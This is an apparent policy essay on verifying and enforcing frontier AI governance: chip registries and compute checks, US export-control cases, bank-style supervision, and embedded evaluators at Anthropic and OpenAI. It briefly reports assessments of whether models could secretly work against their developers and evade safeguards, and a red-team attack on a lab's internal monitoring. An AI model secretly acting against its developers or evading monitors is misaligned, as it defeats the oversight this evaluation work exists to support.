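The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi's state visit to the United States that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. The White House called the AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

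In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let the United States and China warn each other promptly about a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries planned the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN.

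Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Xi did say that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has announced a limit on AI development or agreed to let the other inspect its developers.

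Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, gives reasons why the United States and China might refuse inspection. The United States can regulate its companies at home, but has preferred to protect them from regulation. China can't accept a system that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Chatham House thinks serious international control may come only after a crisis has made inaction worse than cooperation. Nuclear history offers some support for this view. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

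## Controlling AI through chips and data centres

Supporters of compute controls dispute Koonin's claim that inspectors would have nothing distinctive to find, because inspectors could look for the chips. If governments knew where the chips used for frontier training were and what those chips were computing, they could enforce a limit on training without relying on what developers told them.

### Why control chips

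Chips are physical objects, so governments can find and withhold them more easily than data or algorithms. Ten thousand H100s, which are common Nvidia AI chips, draw about 10 megawatts day and night, and their cooling equipment is large enough to see from above.

Inspectors can also measure compute. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that record operations, memory use and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these counters as weak for enforcement against someone determined to cheat, because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

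Controlling AI through chips is attractive mainly because few companies can make advanced ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could therefore track new chips, or halt production, by controlling a handful of sites.

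### A verification scheme

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI chips and found that they largely overlap. Under a typical scheme, each chip would get an identity number at the factory. A registry would then record the chip's location from manufacture to installation in a data centre, and the chip's owner would report any later move.

Governments would also declare their data centres and the chips in them. Other countries could compare these declarations with satellite images, electricity records and their own intelligence. An undeclared building that used as much power as a data centre would raise questions.

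Inspectors would visit the declared sites, compare the chips with the registry and look for unrecorded equipment. Cameras could monitor the sites between visits. Few governments would let foreign inspectors into a building that also held secret military hardware, so *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises states to house such hardware separately from the chips to be inspected.

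The hardest step is finding out what the chips are computing without exposing the developer's secrets. Before a training run, the developer would write a plan listing the data, algorithms and settings. Inspectors could approve the plan before issuing a digital licence that unlocks the chips. During the run, monitoring equipment would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters calculated from the data, the code and saved copies of the weights. A commitment doesn't reveal the file behind it, but if the developer later supplies an altered file, that file won't match the commitment.

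After the training run, the developer would send the real files to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and secured but where neither could read them. Computers there would repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the saved weights. The inspectors would learn only whether the run had followed the rules.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, but repeating a random sample may be enough. Suppose a developer falsified 1 percent of the segments, and inspectors repeated 300 segments, chosen at random after the developer had committed to its records. The inspectors would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false segment.

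If inspectors check only after training, the forbidden model may already exist when they discover it. Checks during training could stop a run when dangerous abilities appeared, but they would have to be quick and automatic. Running them on the developer's own machines might also reveal the tests to the developer.

Engineers could build the monitoring equipment into the chips or attach it to the network that connects them. Harack and colleagues expect new chip features to take years, because manufacturers must design them and data centres must then replace their old chips. Rival governments would also struggle to trust these features, since nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it. Network devices can use older, simpler components that both sides can inspect. A focused effort might produce these devices within months, although nobody knows how difficult or expensive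 it would be to install them everywhere.

### Which agreements governments could verify

Harack and colleagues judged how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement, both today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
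| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Agreements to share or pool resources resemble older agreements on technologies such as civilian nuclear energy, and states can already verify them. But they wouldn't restrain developers. Rules on training depend on verifying computation in data centres, which states can't yet do.

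Some of the hardware for that task already exists. Leading AI chips have "confidential computing" features, which keep data hidden from the machine's owner while processing it and can certify which program ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that these features don't yet work across many AI chips at once, as frontier training would require. Governments would also have to build the neutral data centre and inspect and monitor all the hardware involved.

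Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem difficult. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

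Harack and colleagues make a much more hopeful assumption about politics, since the five years begin only when important governments decide to make the effort. Undeclared sites are another weakness, because the satellites and spies meant to find them will miss more if developers can train large models in small buildings.

Even a good monitoring system would have trouble detecting changes to finished models. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. Once people can download a model's weights, a government that monitors the largest data centres may still miss most of the fine-tuning.

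### What works now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness, though some have versions at different stages.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspection, export controls |
| Needs engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
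| Needs research | Tamper-resistant operation counters, cryptographic proof of training, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve it |

Ansari's table lists eight mechanisms as at least partly usable now, and his text adds controls on chipmaking equipment. Most of these help a government supervise companies on its own territory. A treaty between rival governments would rely much more on the mechanisms that still need research, though physical inspection would help with both domestic supervision and a treaty.

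Even the usable mechanisms have gaps. Software that reads power and network data has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Billing records don't cover a company that owns its chips.

Location checks are among the more promising near-term measures. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The checks would show whether a chip was in roughly the right region, but not what it was computing.

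Any device inside a chip must withstand an owner's attempts to defeat it, but Ansari doesn't think it has to be unbreakable. Against companies, it is enough if cheating costs more than complying. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find the damage. Nuclear seals work on the same principle.

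Off-switches also raise a political problem, because whoever controlled them could shut down another country's computing. Most importing countries would be reluctant to give the United States that power. Requiring several governments to agree to any shutdown might help, but no one has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

Timing may be the greatest difficulty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. He thinks the concentration of chipmaking, which makes it possible to impose new designs, could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. These ratings and dates are rough, since Ansari made the ratings alone from published work and may have missed secret research.

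### When a data centre is too small to find

Koopmanschap and Barten call the compute threshold at which a policy stops being effective its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, at about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent in other chips. A site of that size needs unusually large cooling equipment for its building, but the cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Small sites are also hard to find through electricity records, because a container of chips uses no more power than many ordinary businesses.

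The estimate relies heavily on one test of satellite images. A computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. On the other hand, the test did not include data centres that anyone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think someone who tried might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

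Ownership records can narrow the search for hidden chips. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. An agreement that tracked every new chip would stop that number from growing, so inspectors would mainly have to find chips hidden before the agreement began.

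### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance had halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

If training a model with a given capability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it will take 10^26 ÷ 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^24, after four years. The table converts such figures into numbers of chips, assuming that a training run lasts 100 days and each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

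| Yearly fall | Operations needed after four years | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| No fall | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 9.3 × 10^24 | 2,700 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.3 × 10^23 | 37 |

On these assumptions, the number of chips needed for the run would fall below 10,000 in about a year at the threefold rate, and in less than two years at the slowest rate. A developer could also start the run today with 10,000 chips and finish in about 290 days. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity, so the size of the building needed would shrink faster than the table shows.

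The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and their data end before developers began to get large gains from longer reasoning. The compute needed to produce a model that can help design a weapon may fall at a different rate. Ball estimates that cost falls faster, by a factor of ten each year, partly because cheaper chips also reduce it.

These figures describe how long governments could keep a fixed capability out of reach. But Ansari reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so the largest training runs should remain visible for longer. Governments can supervise the leading companies by monitoring bigger data centres, but to prevent a particular capability forever they would have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

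Some proposals would require better detection than current searches can provide. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four set fixed ceilings on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Inspectors could enforce that rule for new chips if the registry worked, but they would be very unlikely to find every existing cluster of that size.

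### The record of American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues export licences and investigates violations. Its controls limit who can buy chips and don't regulate what American developers do with them, but they are the best evidence so far of whether a government can keep track of chips.

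Enforcement increased sharply in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million, and indictments from 112 to 162. In the 2025 fiscal year, investigations led to 65 convictions, and officials made 1,840 checks on buyers and shipments in 73 countries. Officers posted at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of these checks. The bureau says it greatly expanded its enforcement staff in 2026.

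These totals cover all the bureau's work, including several convictions over guns bound for Mexico and one over aircraft parts for Venezuela. More indictments could also mean more smuggling, better detection or both. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of success, as it is with New York's speed cameras.

In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology and that two other businessmen were in custody. The goods included H100 and more powerful H200 chips, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The smugglers hid who was buying the chips and relabelled them.

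Prosecutors said the network had exported or was preparing to export at least $160 million worth of chips, according to FEDagent's *Law Enforcement Busts $160M AI Chip Smuggling Ring*. The Justice Department said the government had seized over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, enough for a data centre that satellites might miss.

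In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. The alleged scheme was worth nearly eight times all the penalties the bureau counted in 2025. Even a fairly small profit margin could make such fines affordable, so the threat of prison probably matters more to the people involved.

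The government relies on sellers to notice suspicious customers. Fortune (2026) describes a growing number of smuggling cases despite corporate compliance programmes that officials had treated as a complete solution. A seller that asks too few questions may win a large order, much as a driver gains time by speeding. The bureau can punish companies heavily when it has evidence. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty, the legal maximum in that case, against Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a restricted buyer.

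Officials also change what they permit. News of the Houston case came a day after President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China (Washington Times, 2025), so some of the smugglers' goods were about to become legal for certain buyers. In May 2025 the bureau had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad rule on worldwide chip exports. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the bureau had still not formally repealed the rule by mid-2026. The older licence requirements for companies headquartered in China remained.

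Researchers disagree about what the controls have achieved. Ansari cites Belfield, who considers them mostly successful and says most assessments find that little has leaked through. He also cites Cheung, who found that some Chinese chips were approaching recent Western designs and that Chinese models were competing with American ones within months of their release. Both could be right, because controls may make computing scarce and expensive in China while giving Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. In a model by Yoon and colleagues, very strict controls encourage a rival to innovate, and very loose ones allow persistent smuggling.

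The bureau says its controls benefited national security, but it has no comparison like the one researchers had in Oregon, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if American companies had sold chips freely. The prosecutions do show that investigators can uncover large smuggling networks, though sometimes only after many of the chips have gone.

### Stopping or regulating large training runs

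The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* that governments would find a halt easier to enforce than a system of safety rules. He has in mind an international treaty that would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. He asks which kind of agreement would last longer once signed, leaving aside whether governments would sign it.

Under a system of rules, factories would keep producing chips, and inspectors would have to account for every one. If an American shipment disappeared, China would have to decide whether the United States had really lost it. The two countries would also have to agree on safety tests. Each would prefer tests that favoured its own models, and developers could design models to pass them.

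Krueger also considers what happens if a country leaves the agreement. If it still had its chips and models, it could use them for forbidden purposes within days. If it had to rebuild its chip industry first, other governments might have years to negotiate. This is his best argument, because North Korea showed how quickly a country can leave a treaty while keeping what it needs to build a weapon.

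He is also right that a halt would require less judgement, since inspectors would only have to measure compute. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, so after the deadline a single missile of that kind was a violation. But a simple ban still needs inspectors. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons created no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it.

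A halt becomes harder to enforce if countries keep their chips for other work. Harack and colleagues examined crude measures, such as limiting how many chips can be connected at high speed. They think such measures could make large models slower and more expensive to train but probably could not enforce a ban. They cite a study in which certain hardware arrangements raised the cost of forbidden training about a hundredfold. Better algorithms that cut compute needs threefold a year would cancel out that increase in a little over four years. Enforcing a ban would probably require detailed checks on what the chips were computing, much like those needed for regulation.

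Krueger's plan would avoid this problem by removing the chips and the factories. It would miss chips that people had already hidden, but their number could no longer grow and they would eventually wear out. It would also be far more disruptive than a limit on training, because hospitals, scientists and businesses would lose computing power they use for harmless purposes.

A halt would also make cheating more rewarding. Under safety rules, a secret violator competes with lawful developers who keep improving their models. If everyone else has stopped, the violator may gain a lead that nobody can close. This raises *g* in the expected-penalty formula, so inspectors would need a better chance of detecting violations or governments would need to respond more harshly.

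One reader objected that Krueger had arbitrarily set aside the politics of signing a treaty while counting the politics of obeying it. Krueger replied that a planner may assume the power to choose a policy but not the power to control how people behave afterwards. That is a sensible way to compare enforcement, but a government choosing a policy must also consider its chance of adoption. In an invented example, a halt with a 5 percent chance of adoption and an 80 percent chance of working once adopted would succeed 4 percent of the time. Safety rules with a 30 percent chance of adoption and a 40 percent chance of working once adopted would succeed 12 percent of the time. Other numbers could favour the halt.

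Krueger's claim is therefore much stronger for a treaty that removes the means of training than for one that leaves the chips in place. *Treaties, Regulations, and Research can be Complements*, a reply that largely agrees with him, argues against presenting treaties and regulation as alternatives because they depend on some of the same capacities. Governments would need a chip registry and trained inspectors to enforce either a halt or a set of safety rules, so they could start setting up the registry and training inspectors before choosing between the two policies.

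## Bank examiners, auditors and evaluators inside companies

A registry of chips can show where large training runs might happen, but somebody has to look inside a developer to learn whether it took its own safety tests seriously. Governments have long put officials inside banks, and several proposals for AI borrow from that arrangement.

### How bank supervision works

Under supervision, officials examine a firm continuously and confidentially, and can order corrections. The largest American banks have examiners assigned to them all year. The examiners read internal risk reports and loan files, question staff and meet the directors.

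Examiners also rate the bank. The main American scale, CAMELS, runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers capital, the quality of loans and other assets, management, earnings, ready cash and exposure to market movements. The ratings are secret, but a bad one raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can block it from buying other banks.

A bank examiner can act earlier than a traffic officer, who needs an offence before writing a ticket. American law lets regulators intervene against "unsafe or unsound" practices even if the bank has broken no specific rule. The examiner usually starts by identifying in writing a problem that the bank must fix. If the bank doesn't fix it, regulators can issue a binding order, impose fines or remove executives.

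Because bank examinations are confidential, a bank can admit a weakness to its examiners without frightening its depositors, but the public cannot check whether the examiners are doing their job.

Banks accept this oversight because they depend on the state. Koonin says they need a charter, which is official permission to operate; deposit insurance; and access to the central bank, which moves payments and lends in emergencies. Losing any of these could put a bank out of business, so its managers have a strong reason to cooperate long before a regulator threatens to take one away.

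### What examiners saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank used mainly by technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Over the weekend the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer took extraordinary measures to stop the panic from spreading (Tarullo 2026).

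In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank. Examiners had issued six findings in late 2021 about how the bank managed its cash, and three more in May 2022 about its board, risk management and internal audit. That summer they lowered its management rating, and in November they issued a finding on interest rates. When the bank failed it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

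Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement and had not finished it when the bank collapsed. The bank had responded to a breach of its own risk limits by changing the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. An AI developer could similarly adjust a test that its model had failed.

Staff told the reviewers that they had been under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The review also blamed the looser rules that followed a 2018 law. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, favoured stricter rules, so he had some reason to stress that cause. But the dates of the findings don't depend on his opinion. Tarullo also cites a 2025 study by Feldberg, Mott and Cetina, *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*, which seems from its title to blame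 the rules too.

One failure is a poor measure of bank supervision as a whole, since the public rarely hears about the banks that examiners corrected. But the failure does show that access and legal power are not enough if officials are slow to use them. Seven months is a long time in AI development, where a company may release several models in a year.

### Three designs for AI

In 2026 an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* proposed bank-style examiners for frontier developers. Koonin sees "genuine merit" in the idea. Examiners would be in continuous contact with a company, receive confidential information and require it to reduce risks before they become public crises. He thinks this suits AI better than a single safety test before release, because models have so many uses and change so fast. He also warns that the record-keeping could turn into "compliance theater".

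A second design comes from the stock market. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a similar body for AI developers. This body could require developers to have outside experts test a model before its release.

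The argument for the body is that a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later, and may lose customers to competitors and then the investors who pay for its computing power. A rule that binds every competitor removes that disadvantage. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency would have to approve. The companies would fund the body, which could then offer market salaries, and they would lend it safety staff to help write the audit rules.

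FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so none can easily dominate it. In a body of five or ten AI developers, each would account for a large share of the membership and budget. Lawfare answers that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least include the government and outsiders. That is a fair reply if the independent directors can outvote the companies.

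Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has proposed registration and private regulators. In 2023 she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models, to which developers would disclose information in confidence. Officials would then know which developers to watch. They could also have some leverage over them if the law barred companies from selling or buying unregistered models.

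Her other proposal, set out with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), would create an industry of private regulators. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private firms to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would withdraw the licences of any that failed to achieve the results.

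Competition could also reward leniency, because a developer would prefer the regulator that troubled it least. American banking has had this problem. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw and had a reputation for leniency. Several of the largest firms it supervised failed or were rescued in the next two years, and Congress abolished the agency in 2010. Hadfield's scheme would need a government able to notice a lax regulator before an accident exposed it, and catastrophic accidents are too rare to be a regular measure of performance.

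### Could a developer leave?

Koonin's main objection, which applies to all three designs, is that banks are tied to the country that charters them, whereas an AI developer that disliked its supervisors could move abroad, spread its work over many places, or publish its weights so that nobody controlled them.

Moving would be much harder for today's leading developers than this suggests. They need enormous numbers of chips, and would need just as many if they spread the work over several countries. The United States has most of the world's computing power for AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a critic's list that puts Anthropic's computing deals at $500 billion. The company has also filed to sell shares to the public, which ties it to American securities law and to investors who would want to know why it was leaving. If it left, it would still want American customers,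 and the US government could forbid it to sell to them.

Publishing the weights is easier, but a company that earns its money by charging for access would be giving away its product. The threat to publish is more believable from a developer that earns its money elsewhere, such as from advertising. A supervisor could reduce the danger by requiring notice before any release of weights, but to enforce that rule it would have to intervene before the company uploaded the file.

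For now, these dependencies give an American supervisor little leverage, because no general law makes access to chips, customers or capital conditional on accepting examiners. Congress could pass such a law. Part of the leverage over banks also came from legislation, since federal deposit insurance dates only from 1933. Koonin is still right that a domestic supervisor has no authority over developers abroad, and leverage over domestic developers would weaken if a frontier model came to need far fewer chips.

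### Audit laws in Illinois and California

An audit is more limited than supervision. The auditor examines a company at intervals, compares what it did with a standard and reports the result, but can't order the company to change anything.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of frontier developers, which California's SB 53 does not require. The value of such an audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks only whether developers followed their own published safety plans, a developer with a vague plan will pass more easily than one with a demanding plan.

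California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would reward companies for accepting private oversight. The attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model could use the certificate as a defence if sued over injury or property damage. The bill resembles Ball's plan for private governance and shares its main weakness, which is that a victim may have no one to sue if the certifier is careless.

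The 2025 text of AB 1405, another California bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report auditors' misconduct to that agency. Enrolment would help clients and officials find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained, but it would not show that the auditor can judge a frontier model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Two AI companies have promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for a law. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

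Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Those terms were soon in dispute. People quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish and feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

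On 15 October, Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They received company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may not give them customer data, legally privileged communications or details of how the models are built, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

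METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with resident examiners in banks. METR's team has similar access, but unlike a bank examiner, who works in secret and can have orders issued, it can publish and can't order anything. It can stay only as long as Anthropic allows. Its influence depends on the company's fear of a bad report, or on officials who read one and have the authority to act.

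Earlier work suggests that such access is useful. METR says that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which it reported in March 2026. In November, after a separate review, it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of the conclusions matched his own. He also said that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" because explaining the acceleration would help others go faster. The redactions made METR's work harder to check, so the public could not verify an important finding.

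### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a different task and different terms.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
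| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards, and a test of its monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inside of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

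Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a company can limit an assessment without censoring its conclusions. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026).

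Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. These conversations matter because an outsider may not know which documents to ask for. OpenAI replied that assessors can request interviews with other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

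The programme falls short of Altman's promise, because an employee doesn't need permission to speak to most colleagues. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. A few weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe the two men will be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

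### Expertise

A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum, but evaluators of AI have no comparable figure. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the results become less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of AI agents working together.

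The amount of material is also a problem. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as quoted in Mother Jones. More staff and more time would help but would cost money.

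### Who pays the auditor

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $4 million a year from one developer, expects to keep the contract for ten years, and finds a serious problem. Reporting it would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $12 million. Hiding it carries a 5 percent chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $100 million, an expected loss of $5 million. With these invented figures, an auditor that cared only about money would keep quiet. If someone other than the developer chose and paid the auditor, the $12 million loss would disappear, and hiding the problem would cost the auditor more than reporting it.

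Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors. In a randomised experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck a sample of the readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution, so rechecking would be harder, but random assignment and a common fund would work in the same way.

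Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day the company announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published minimum conditions for independence. They wrote that evaluators' pay should not depend on their findings and that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, because Anthropic had earlier announced a joint business group with the firm and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had the same conflict in 2000, when it earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies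 they audit.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, while Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. METR has the stronger claim to independence but may have far less to spend.

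### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, which can happen without bribery. An evaluator who relies on a company for information may avoid offending it, or may hope to work there one day. Companies can also buy evaluation firms. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which address the movement of individuals.

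Some protections for companies could make capture worse. Reuters reports that developers discussed barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but leave an evaluator dependent on one company and unable to compare it with its rivals.

Public officials face pressures too. In a 2014 study, Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared state and federal examiners who inspect the same American banks in turn, on a fixed schedule. Because both rated the same banks, differences between banks could not explain differences in the ratings. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They seemed to be lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources.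 A Californian agency supervising AI developers would have the same economic reason to be lenient, since those companies help to balance the state's budget.

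## The European AI Office since August 2026

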